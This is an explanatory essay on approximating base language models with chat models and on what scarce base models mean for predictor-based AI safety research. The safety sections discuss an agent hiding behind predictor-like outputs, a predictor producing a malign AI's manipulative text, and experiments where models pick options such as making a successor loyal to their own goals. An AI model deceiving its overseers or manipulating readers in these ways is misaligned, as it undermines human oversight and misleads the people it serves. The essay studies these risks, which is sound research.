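When a developer releases only the chat version of a model, people who want the base version have to approximate it with the chat version. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. In Interconnects' *gpt-oss*, Nathan Lambert wrote that anyone following the field would have expected this, but that it "matters substantially for researchers". Customers of a closed model such as Claude have never had access to the base version.

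The usual methods change only the chat model's input text, not its parameters, so the quality of the imitation is limited by how much of the base model's ability remains after post-training.

### One passage, three prompts

Prefilling means writing the first words of a chat model's reply and letting the model continue. Raw completion means feeding the model plain text without the chat template, as people do with a base model. The third method is to paste a passage into an ordinary chat and ask the model to continue it.

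Suppose the passage is the start of a letter, "Dear Priya, the sea rises because". The table shows the text a Llama 3 chat model would read in each case. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) sets out the markers that the Llama 3 chat template puts around a user's message. The table describes these markers in words and leaves out the optional system message.

| Method | What the model reads, in order | What it writes next |
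|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | Start marker, user's header, "Write to a child about the tides.", end-of-turn marker, assistant's header, "Dear Priya, the sea rises because" | The rest of the sentence |
| Raw completion | Start marker, "Dear Priya, the sea rises because" | The rest of the sentence |
| Asking | Start marker, user's header, "Continue this letter: Dear Priya, the sea rises because", end-of-turn marker, assistant's header | A new reply |

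With prefilling, the letter is already part of the assistant's reply, so the most likely next words finish the sentence. Raw completion removes the assistant role. Asking the model to continue the letter leaves it free to begin with "Here is the rest of the letter" or to start again from "Dear Priya". The request also has to ask clearly for a continuation, or the model may analyse the passage instead, as happened in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*.

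Prefilling might help because it replaces the start of an answer with the user's own words, and base and chat versions disagree most there, as Lin and colleagues found with Llama 2. But it can't change the model's chat tuning, which still affects the words that come later.

### Who still allows it

Anyone running an open-weight chat model on their own machine can use all three methods, because their own software assembles the text. Customers of a hosted model can use only the methods that the provider's interface allows.

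Anthropic used to encourage prefilling, and its *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* called it a powerful technique for skipping preambles, forcing a format such as JSON and keeping a character consistent in role-play. In November 2026, however, its *Prompting best practices* guide said that Claude Mythos Preview and all models from Claude 4.6 onwards reject a request that ends with a partly written reply. Earlier models still accept such requests, but Claude Haiku 4.5 is the only one of them that the guide treats as current.

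Anthropic's only stated reason is that its models now follow instructions well enough to make most uses of prefilling unnecessary. It recommends a separate feature for fixed formats and a plain instruction for skipping preambles. To resume an interrupted reply, it suggests pasting the end of the reply into a new message and asking Claude to continue. This is a reasonable substitute for someone whose connection dropped, but not for someone studying how the model continues text, because the model is then responding to a request about the passage, not just continuing it.

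There may be a second reason, which Anthropic doesn't give. By October 2025 Anthropic had already disallowed prefilling when extended thinking was on, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it replies. In several of the newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5, thinking is always on. If the customer writes the start of the reply, the model has no chance to reason first.

Customers who reach Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud have the same restriction, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). Agno's software for building agents now adds a user message to any prefilled request so that it doesn't fail. The model then responds to the added message, so an experimenter who relied on software like this could think they were prefilling when they weren't.

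Raw completion has almost disappeared from the big closed providers. In 2025 Anthropic called its old text interface a legacy product that future models wouldn't support, and OpenAI retired gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and davinci-002, which both accepted raw text. Smaller companies can be more flexible. NovelAI, for example, allows prefilling with GLM-4.6.

Companies that host open-weight models set their own rules on prefilling and raw completion, and customers can easily test both. To test prefilling, they can send the start of a reply, cut off mid-sentence, and see whether the model finishes the sentence. To test raw completion, they can compare the number of input tokens the host bills with their own count. If the host bills a dozen more, it has probably added the chat template.

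### How much variety post-training removes

A chat model imitating a base model has to make up for what post-training changed, and the best-measured change is the loss of variety. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with Meta's own chat model and three versions trained with the Tulu recipe. One of the three had only supervised training on examples (SFT), one also had direct preference optimization (DPO), and one had both plus reinforcement learning.

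They first asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers. The base models' answers were fairly close to uniform, while the post-trained models strongly favoured 7. By a standard measure, the post-trained models' answers were roughly ten times further from uniform, or more. The base models also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin, so post-training seems to have exaggerated an existing bias.

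Asking for ten numbers at once made the post-trained models look much better, and at 70 billion parameters three of the four were closer to uniform than the base model. They did this by avoiding repeats. Ten truly random draws from eleven numbers usually contain about three repeats, and only about one sequence in 650 contains none. Every post-trained model most often produced no repeats, while the base models most often produced three.

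The games in the study show how much a model loses by being predictable. Each model played 500 ten-round games of rock paper scissors against a program that could read its probabilities and always countered its most likely move. In a hiding game, the same kind of opponent searched whichever of seven places the model was most likely to choose. The table gives the win rate minus the loss rate for the 70-billion-parameter models, in percentage points.

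| Model | Rock paper scissors | Hiding game |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, SFT only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's chat version | −50.1 | −38.0 |

West and Potts also ran small poetry contests on four topics. In each, people compared five poems from each of three models. They picked a poem by the base model as the most original every time, but never as the most pleasant, and as their overall favourite once. Four contests are too few to say much about poetry, but they suggest that people can recognise originality without preferring it, which would matter to anyone who trains a model on people's preferences.

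The post-trained models read these prompts inside their templates and the base models didn't, so the study can't separate the effect of the template from that of the parameters. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) come closer in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They used 13 checkpoints of AI2's 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks. Their main measure was the average difference in meaning between answers to the same prompt. The final reasoning model, Think, kept 38% of the base model's variety, and the final Instruct model kept 34%.

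Karouzos and colleagues then prefilled Think's reply with an empty reasoning section, so that it answered directly. Accuracy fell by 18% on school maths problems and 32% on a programming test, but in almost every task the variety didn't return. They conclude that the loss of variety is in the parameters and that changing the format of the reply can't fix it. Their experiment supports this for one kind of prefill, but it didn't test prefilling the opening of a document. They also cite other work in which the chat template itself reduced variety.

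Their data also shows that measuring variety by wording alone can mislead. When Think wrote stories, its score for varied wording rose from the base model's 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so it was telling much the same story in different words. Some of a base model's variety consists of mistakes, and an imitation that recovered all of the variety would have to reproduce them. When the researchers counted only correct answers, the drop in variety from the base model shrank to 38% of its original size on a programming test and to 83% on a test of following precise instructions.

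Six more checkpoints in the study came from reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model, without supervised training first. These kept 93% of the base model's variety on average. If a developer releases a model of this kind, it is probably a better stand-in for the base model than the ordinary chat version.

### Asking for several answers at once

Chat models give more varied answers when a single prompt asks for several. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ask the model for five responses, each with a probability, sampled at random either from the full distribution or only from its unlikely end.

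One test of Verbalized Sampling compared poems from each training stage of a Tulu model with 70 billion parameters. The base model scored 45.4% for variety of meaning. Directly requesting one poem at a time scored 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, while Verbalized Sampling stayed at around 30%. After DPO, Verbalized Sampling kept about 66.8% of the base model's variety, compared with 23.8% for the direct request.

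Zhang and colleagues blame the narrowing on the people who rate answers for training. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, and found that raters tended to call the answer with the higher probability under a base model more helpful. If a model learns from such ratings, then among equally good answers its probabilities should follow

p_chat(y) ∝ p_base(y)^γ, with γ greater than 1

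This has the same form as the power distribution that Karan and Du sample from. With γ = 3, if the base model gives one joke a probability of 50% and two others 25% each, the chat model gives them 80%, 10% and 10%.

The theory covers only preference training, so it can't be the whole explanation. In the Tulu figures, variety fell by 24.6 points during supervised training, before any preference training, and by 10 points during DPO. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) attributes the earlier loss to the example answers used in supervised training. These cover a narrow range of subjects and plots, and the model learns that range along with how to behave as an assistant. Consistent with this, models in the paper's experiments became less varied the more closely they fitted the examples.

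It's unclear how much Verbalized Sampling gains by asking for probabilities as well as a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares the method with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions that have many. With up to 50 answers, Llama 8B covered 89.8% of the possibilities with probabilities and 88.6% without, while GPT-4o covered 84.3% with them and 89.8% without. In Zhang and colleagues' study, people rated the variety of jokes from 1 to 4. The direct request got 1.83, a plain list 2.93 and Verbalized Sampling 3.01. The probabilities helped more for poems, where the scores were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39.

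Asking for a list also doesn't close the gap in larger models. Springer and colleagues had Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models write stories beginning "Once upon a time", and another model labelled each story's location, genre, main character's name and five other features. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, while larger chat models mostly wrote less varied ones. Asking for several stories in one prompt helped, but the larger chat models' stories were still much less varied than the base models'. This needn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' finding that larger models gain more from Verbalized Sampling, since a larger model can gain more variety and still have less than its base model.

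### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

A chat model may state the right probabilities but be unable to answer in those proportions. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to write the distribution down, it gave 70% and 30%.

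The score for such results is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It's 0 when the two sets are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Always answering A when its target probability is 0.70 scores 0.30. Over five tasks of this kind, GPT-4o averaged 0.52 when drawing answers from the distribution and 0.03 when describing it.

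The second number is less impressive than it looks because the prompt stated the distribution and the model only had to repeat it. A test with 100 questions from Pew's opinion surveys is more informative because the prompt didn't include the results. GPT-4o's distance from the real results averaged 0.46 when it answered as each of 100 invented people in turn, and 0.22 when it estimated the results in one call. The single call was clearly closer to the American public's answers, but nobody checked whether it was also closer to a base model's.

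Jang and colleagues compared base and chat versions of three model families on the drawing tasks, and the base version did better on average in all three. The average distance (lower is better) was 0.19 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.34 for the chat version, 0.20 and 0.45 for Mistral 7B, and 0.20 and 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. The base models were still unreliable, since each failed both of the harder five-way tasks. On one 70/30 task, the chat version of Llama did much better than the base version.

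Their most useful experiment for judging imitations kept the prompt fixed and changed only the parameters. They added a growing share of the parameter difference between the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5 to the base model. The average distance rose from 0.198 with none of the difference added to 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 125% of it. Since the prompt never changed, the increase came from the parameters, and rewording the prompt couldn't have fixed it. Raising the temperature wouldn't have helped much with GPT-4o either. On some tasks the gap between the top two logits was over 14. Restoring a 70/30 split from a gap of 14 would take a temperature of about 17, but the API allows at most 2.

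The remaining option is to retrain the model. In August 2025 Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech, trained gpt-oss-20b a little further to continue ordinary text and published the result as gpt-oss-20b-base. VentureBeat reports that, after criticism on social media, he said he had recovered the base model's distribution "with some error", not its weights. Outsiders can't measure that error because OpenAI never released the base model.

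### When the chat model writes the user's part

Xu and colleagues found some evidence that chat models still predict text other than their own answers. They gave Llama 3 chat models only the start marker and the user's header, the part of the template that comes just before the user's message. The models then wrote a plausible user's question.

Xu and colleagues then had the same models answer the questions, which gave them 4 million question-and-answer pairs without writing any questions themselves. More than half of the questions in the set from the 70-billion-parameter model asked for information. Much of the rest involved creative writing, advice, planning or maths, which resembles what people ask chatbots for. When they trained the base version of Llama 3 8B on these pairs, it performed about as well as Meta's chat version on some tests.

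Xu and colleagues report that the method works even on models whose developers excluded the user's messages from the training objective, although a model trained only to answer has no obvious reason to write good questions. They guess that the models have memorised the distribution of instructions. But the questions are the kind people type to an assistant, which is only a small part of what a base model can predict. A base model can also continue a diary or a forum argument. The chat models also play the user's role unreliably, and in longer conversations the smaller one sometimes stopped writing as the user.

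### Does it match the text or the probabilities?

A chat model imitating a base model may match the base model's text, its probabilities, or neither. To check which, a researcher needs a model family whose developer has released both the base and chat versions, such as Olmo 3 or Llama 3.1.

To compare the text, they would give the base model and the imitation the same few hundred openings, sample from both at a temperature of 1 without truncation, and train a classifier to tell the continuations apart. The imitation passes if the classifier is right only half the time. A variety score alone isn't enough, because two models can be equally varied in different ways. For example, one might vary its plots and the other its mistakes.

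To compare the probabilities, they would feed both models the same real documents, with the same tokens before each position, and average the total variation distance over all N positions:

D = (1/N) Σₜ ½ Σᵢ |p_base(i) − p_imitation(i)|

where i runs over all the possible next tokens at position t. Comparing only which token each model ranks first would miss a lot. In Jang and colleagues' experiment with Qwen2.5, the probability of the most likely answer rose from 0.59 to 0.95 as they added the chat model's changes. If both models favour the same token, a ranking shows no difference at all, but everything else has shrunk from 41% of the probability to 5%.

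If a chat model's next-token probabilities match a base model's in every context, its sampled text will match too, because the text is drawn from those probabilities. Similar text is much weaker evidence that the probabilities match. Asking for a list of poems can produce a varied set even when the model's next-token probabilities are still heavily concentrated on a few tokens. The model also generates the numbers that Verbalized Sampling puts beside each poem as text. They may be good estimates, but they aren't the probabilities the model used.

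By this standard, Verbalized Sampling partly succeeds on text, producing about two thirds of the variety of one base model on one task, but the probability test can't be applied to it. Both tests can be applied to prefilling and raw completion. The best evidence for raw completion is still Šekrst's finding that tuned models return to much of their base behaviour without the template, but her models were small and she measured only how they describe themselves. None of these studies runs both tests on all three methods, although a university group could do so with a 7-billion-parameter model on one graphics card. A good result would apply only to the model family tested, because the narrowing differs between training recipes. For a closed model, only the developer has the base version needed for the comparison.

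## What scarce base models mean for predictor-based safety research

The safety research plan that Hubinger and colleagues proposed in 2023 depends on the model being a predictor. An imperfect copy of a base model is therefore a poor substitute for a real one in this research, though it is good enough for many other purposes, such as writing varied stories. If outsiders can get strong models only as assistants, they may not be able to find out whether the plan would work.

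### What the plan asks of a model

Hubinger and colleagues want a model to predict the most useful text that *people* would write. In their running example, someone writes a prompt implying that good AI alignment research exists, and the model predicts what that research looks like.

A prompt to a base model can specify only what text appeared, not what is true. Suppose an AI predicts what a security camera will show in a vault that holds a diamond. If a thief steals the diamond and puts a screen showing it in front of the lens, a perfect prediction still shows a diamond. For a language model, the "camera" is the whole process that turns events into training data. People write things, a crawler collects some of them, and the developer filters the result and splits it into tokens.

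Their first attempt had this problem. They gave text-davinci-003, a post-trained model, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that no single solution exists. That is a sensible prediction, since documents with such titles rarely contain a full solution. When they added "ARC Technical Report" (for the Alignment Research Center) to the title, the model wrote an introduction that claimed to present one. This was bolder, but nobody could tell whether it was the best the model could do.

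A predictor also revises its whole picture of the world to fit the prompt, and it infers a stranger world when the prompt is less likely. If the prompt includes a report that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about him might infer that he went home to his family. A model with data showing that he grew up there might infer that there was an earthquake.

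### Why it has to be a pure predictor

A pure predictor gives the best prediction for each token and does nothing to make later tokens easier to predict. A model optimizing for accuracy over a whole passage could repeat words in a loop, which is easy to predict. A very capable one might try to get hold of more computers. Hubinger and colleagues hope that tools for inspecting networks can catch any agent that only pretends to be a predictor. Reading the outputs can't expose such an agent, because it could write the same text as a real predictor until it had a reason not to.

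Even a genuine predictor can be dangerous if the text it predicts comes from another AI. Their example is chess. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game was almost certainly the work of people, while in 2022 it was almost certainly the work of a program. Let π be the share of documents that AIs write, and let a and h be the chances that an AI's document and a person's document are as good as the prompt implies. An ideal predictor then gives an AI author the probability

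P(AI | good) = πa / (πa + (1 − π)h)

Suppose, with invented figures, that AIs write 2% of research papers, and that one AI paper in 100 and one human paper in 10,000 is outstanding. An ordinary paper then has about a 2% chance of having an AI author, and an outstanding one has a 67% chance. Prompting a base model for better work therefore makes it more likely to predict an AI's work, some of which might be written to manipulate the reader.

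The model doesn't need to be superintelligent for this to go wrong. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who does their best to write what a malign superintelligence would write, and whose advice nobody should follow. They also point out that asking for text from the future is safe if that future has no malign AIs and dangerous if it has many, so careless use of the plan helps only in worlds that were going to be fine anyway. They therefore spend much of their effort looking for prompts that keep the model predicting people.

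### The argument from scarcity

Safety plans that rely on predictors need to be tested on predictors. The worst dangers of these plans arise only when the predictor is very capable, since a weak model can't write useful research or imitate a clever manipulator. People outside the leading companies can't use a base model that capable, now that OpenAI has shut down davinci-002 without a successor, so only those companies can run the most important tests.

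The argument has some merit, but it is weaker than it looks, mainly because the tests don't all need the same model.

### What chat models get wrong

The need to test on predictors is the best-supported part of the argument. OpenAI still sold the base model davinci when Hubinger and colleagues wrote their paper, but their printed samples came from post-trained models. They explain in a footnote that davinci tended to repeat itself at a temperature of zero. Experiments on degeneration suggest that this is close to the worst setting for a base model, so ordinary sampling would probably have worked better.

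Using text-davinci-002 instead of a base model weakens their main illustration. They had the model write an article on the future of AI, which ended "This article was written by an AI writer." When they asked for the author at the start of the article instead, the model answered "Sophia". They take the ending as a sign that the model had come to predict an AI author, but they admit that post-training may have made it more likely to call itself an AI. A base model would have been a much cleaner test because it has had no post-training.

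*Me, Myself, and AI* (Laine et al., 2024) tested 16 models, including GPT-4's base model, for situational awareness, meaning what a model knows about itself and its circumstances. Its more than 13,000 questions covered such things as whether a model can recognise its own text, predict its own behaviour, and tell a test from real use. The chat models did better than their base versions on the situational awareness questions, but not on general knowledge. Someone who had only the chat versions would therefore have overestimated how well the base models do on these questions. A base model's low score is still ambiguous, because a model that predicts human authors is unlikely to answer as itself, and a different prompt might have raised the score.

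Hubinger and colleagues think it plausible that many post-trained models are still predictors, with post-training acting like a long prompt. If they are right, tests on chat models would also provide evidence about predictors. But checking their hypothesis requires comparing a chat model with its base version, so researchers still need the base version.

### Which year counts as the present

To use a predictor as a forecaster, someone might give it a heading from a research forum dated 2050. A model trained on no text from 2050 may write what a person today would write under a false date. Hubinger and colleagues guess that current models mostly do this. In their informal check, text-davinci-002 often classified newspaper articles as inauthentic when they carried dates after 2022, even if it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. But it could reject an article dated 2050 and accept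 the same article dated 2100, and it did not flag snow in New York in July as a problem.

A cleaner measurement on base models comes from van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* They gave 13 base models openings such as "In 1960 there", and compared the probability of past-tense verbs ("was", "were") with that of present and future ones ("is", "are", "will"). The implied current year is the first year y for which

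p_y(past) < p_y(present or future)

On average, the estimated year missed the true end of the training data by about 10 months, compared with 2.7 years for the best earlier method tested. A base model's grammar therefore places 2050 firmly in the future.

Base models can be unreliable at identifying the current year. When prompted with ten openings such as "Story: The year is", the base version of OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters gave answers that averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 2016. Their training data ended in 2023, and after supervised post-training both models answered 2023 every time. Van Adrichem and colleagues also found that stating a new date in a system prompt changed the year models gave in 94.6% of cases but shifted their verb tenses in only 1.7%. System prompts are used with chat models, so a base model might respond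 differently to a dated document, but the result is discouraging for a plan that relies on putting a future date at the top of a document.

As remedies, Hubinger and colleagues suggest training on text in date order, so that the model always predicts later text from earlier text, or labeling every document with its date and web address. Researchers have tried small versions of both ideas. *Metadata Might Make Language Models Better* (2022) describes models that saw a date marker with each historical passage in training. They could estimate the year of unseen 100-token passages much better than simple baselines, although they may have relied on years mentioned in the text. *Future Language Modeling from Temporal Document History* (2024) reports that models using the dated history of research abstracts wrote better versions of later abstracts than models without it, according to automatic scores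 and human judges. Continuing the abstracts of one academic field is far easier than predicting decades of progress in a new one.

### Models that stop in 1913 or 1930

Researchers can check forecasts today if they come from a model whose training text stops long ago, whereas they can't yet check a forecast for 2050. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, nearly all from books in Harvard's library. They deleted library stamps, donors' notes, editors' credits and web addresses, and built their own tokenizer so that its token list would contain no modern words.

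They then scored 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, from 1700 to 2025, by how improbable the model found each description:

bits per byte = (total negative log-probability) / (ln 2 × length in bytes)

A rise in surprisal of 0.1 bits per byte makes a 100-byte description about 1,000 times less probable. For models with historical cut-offs, surprisal was higher for descriptions of events after the cut-off, while it stayed fairly flat for Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data runs to the end of 2023. Since people today wrote the descriptions for every period, an old model's unfamiliarity with modern prose should affect all the dates alike, so the rise probably reflects the events themselves.

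*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports a similar test on a larger model, trained on 260 billion tokens from before 1931. The test measured the model's surprise at nearly 5,000 event descriptions from the *New York Times*. Surprise rose for events after 1930, most sharply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This is a first measurement of how quickly a predictor's foresight fades. It doesn't show that the model can forecast, because giving a true event a moderate probability after the fact is much easier than singling it out beforehand.

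Some of the evidence is unreliable because text from after Talkie's training cutoff leaked into its training data. The model can recall that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936, as well as facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany. These facts probably came from misdated documents and later editors' footnotes, so any apparent forecast of such events may be recall.

These models also have no AI-written text in their training data, which no filter on modern data can fully guarantee. Hubinger and colleagues wondered whether developers could build large enough datasets from a time when AIs were less common. The training data of a model with a 1930 cutoff includes stories about robots, but when the model is prompted for the work of an outstanding author, the author it predicts is almost certainly human. These models are less capable, as the scores that Luo and colleagues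 collected on two multiple-choice tests show.

| Model | Training text | Parameters | School science (ARC-Easy) | Common sense (HellaSwag) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM-v2 | 1800–1875 | 1.2 billion | 30.3% | 25.9% |
| GPT-1900 | To 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 36.1% |
| Talkie | To 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | To 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 48.8% |
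| Qwen3-4B | To 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 65.9% |

Talkie barely beats a version of GPT-2 with an eighth of its parameters, partly because of bad scans. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, training on machine-transcribed old books gave only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. They estimate that the supply of old text could exceed a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Researchers can already compare talkie with a model of the same design trained on web text, which talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* offers for download.

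A later cut-off would reduce a model's ability less. Luo and colleagues cite families of models with yearly cut-offs from 2000 to 2024, built mainly for finance, where a model whose training data includes later prices is useless for testing a trading rule. The largest of these models has 4 billion parameters. The method is also spreading beyond English. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a classical Chinese model with a historical cut-off.

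### Changing what a model reads about AI

If a predictor may end up predicting an AI, it matters what sort of AI it predicts. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four base models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on about 550 billion tokens of text, varying only the text about AI. They trained one on ordinary web data and another on the same data with most discussion of AI removed. They trained the other two on the ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, in which AIs facing a dangerous choice behaved well for one model and badly for the other.

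They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two options. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The table shows how often the models picked the misaligned option. The synthetic documents covered only the scenarios in the first column.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Scenarios the documents covered | Scenarios they didn't cover |
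|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web data | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The fall to 9% and 6% is well supported because it also appeared in scenarios that the added documents never mentioned. The evidence that gloomy writing about AI makes models worse is weaker. Guessing would give 50%, and the models trained on ordinary data and those trained with extra documents about misbehaviour both scored close to that. The misbehaviour documents also made no difference on the new scenarios. Removing discussion of AI did help, but it took out over 9% of the pretraining data, which may have had other effects.

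The differences partly persisted after post-training. With a system prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on documents about aligned AIs picked the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Oddly, the model trained on documents about misaligned AIs also did better than the ordinary one after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that training on descriptions of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

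For other researchers, the most useful finding is that adding 500 million synthetic tokens in a short extra phase after mid-training shifted the base model more than spreading ten times as many through the whole run. A full run took about 20,000 hours on an Nvidia H100, or $40,000 at the $2 an hour assumed earlier. At the same price, the training run for Trinity Large comes to about $3.2 million, which makes the four-way comparison too expensive to repeat casually at that size. Extending the training of an existing checkpoint by a billion tokens is far cheaper, although nobody knows whether the same number of tokens would shift a model that large.

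The same finding is a reason for caution about open base checkpoints, because developers put selected and synthetic text in this late phase of training, and most don't publish that text. If 500 million tokens can change how a model expects an AI to behave, a checkpoint's undocumented final phase could easily do so too.

### Does the danger need a very capable model?

Only some predictor-based safety research needs highly capable base models. To give an AI author a high probability, a model only has to know that AIs write things and that some are better than people at some tasks. Hubinger and colleagues say that malign AIs could enter the predictions well before any exist. Researchers could test this today by adding "This was written by" to chess games, proofs and research abstracts of rising quality, and measuring how the probability of an AI author changes in base models of several sizes.

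Capability matters more for whether anyone would want to use the plan. Tests on a small model can't show whether a careful prompt can get a predictor to write research that its readers couldn't have written themselves, or how harmful a strong model's imitation of a malign AI would be.

Hubinger and colleagues worry that a model will treat unlikely text as a prompt rather than a real document. It might then continue with a longer prompt, or predict whatever a language model would write. They suspect that detecting a fake document is easier than making one. If so, the problem should grow with capability, and tests on small models could understate it. Comparing several sizes of model from one family would at least show the direction of the trend.

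### Reports on GPT-4's base model

The few reports from users of GPT-4's base model are relevant to that worry, because some users said it had named the author of a comment from the text alone. A model that can do this might also work out that a "document" came from a safety researcher.

The evidence is thin. A commenter in *All of janus's Comments + Replies* tried the same feat on ordinary ChatGPT. It correctly named Gwern when they worded the request as a quotation to complete, but two other attempts failed. They warned that the comparison was probably unfair because the models' training data may have ended at different dates. Another commenter, Jacob Pfau, pointed out that Gwern was an easy case, with more than 11,000 comments on the site. The exchange suggests that the chat version keeps some of the ability that impressed people in the base model, if the prompt looks enough like a document.

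Nobody outside OpenAI could check the original claim properly. Janus's *Impressions from base GPT-4* didn't include the outputs it was based on. Impressions are useful for deciding what to test, but they can't replace a list of prompts, a count of successes and a second team testing the same model.

### Can the companies do it themselves?

The companies can run any of these tests because a developer that pretrains a model has its base version. They also have people who care about the plan. Hubinger was working at Anthropic when the paper appeared, and Levine and colleagues thank Anthropic for funding or computing power. Scarce access therefore doesn't mean that nobody can test a frontier predictor.

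The complaint is stronger when it is about publication. An outsider who finds no published test can't tell whether a company never ran one, ran one and found nothing, or found something it preferred to keep quiet. This matters because the plan is a safety claim. If a company said it could safely get research out of its base model by careful prompting, outsiders would need more evidence than its word.

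A different reply is that the subject matters less than it did in 2023, because the systems people use are all post-trained and increasingly work as agents. This is a strong objection to spending much effort on the plan. But a company could keep a base model for internal research without selling it, which is roughly what the plan requires. Hubinger and colleagues meant the plan only for work at or slightly above human level, so if capabilities pass that range before anyone tests it, the chance to use it will have passed, even if it would have worked.

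### Which questions need a frontier base model

Open checkpoints support more of this research than the argument from scarcity suggests. DeepSeek's largest has 1.6 trillion parameters, so size is no longer the obstacle. The harder problem is that the stronger open base models tend to be less well documented. If DeepSeek V4 Pro Base gave AI authors a high probability, the cause could be the reasoning in the formula above or a large amount of chatbot text in its training data. Pythia, which dates from before chatbots were common, could serve as a control. K2 Horizon may be the best compromise between strength and documentation, because IFM released its data and researchers could search it for AI-written text.

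Researchers could start on these questions with models that anyone can download:

| Question | Models that would serve | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Does better writing make an AI author more probable? | DeepSeek V4 Base, K2 Horizon, Pythia | The probability of an AI author as quality rises |
| Does a future date produce a forecast or present-day text? | Models with yearly cut-offs, talkie | Text for the years after the cut-off and what happened |
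| Do date and address labels help? | Small models trained from scratch | Forecasts with and without the labels |
| Does late text about AI change larger models? | Trinity TrueBase | The same scenarios before and after extra training |
| Is a chat model still a predictor? | Olmo 3, from base to final version | Probabilities on ordinary documents at each stage |

Some questions can only be answered with a frontier base model. One is whether careful prompting can get research out of it that matches the work of the company's own chat model, since nobody will adopt a safer method that does much worse work. Another is how often the strongest predictors treat a prompt as a prompt rather than as the document it imitates. A third, and probably the hardest, is whether such a model is a predictor at all. Answering that requires access to the network's internals, and the tools for reading them aren't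 yet good enough to give a confident answer even on small models.

Researchers outside the companies could begin the first two under the arrangement that Casper and colleagues suggest for audits, with an open checkpoint as the mock model. If they published their prompts and scoring rules before asking a company to run them, a refusal would at least be public.
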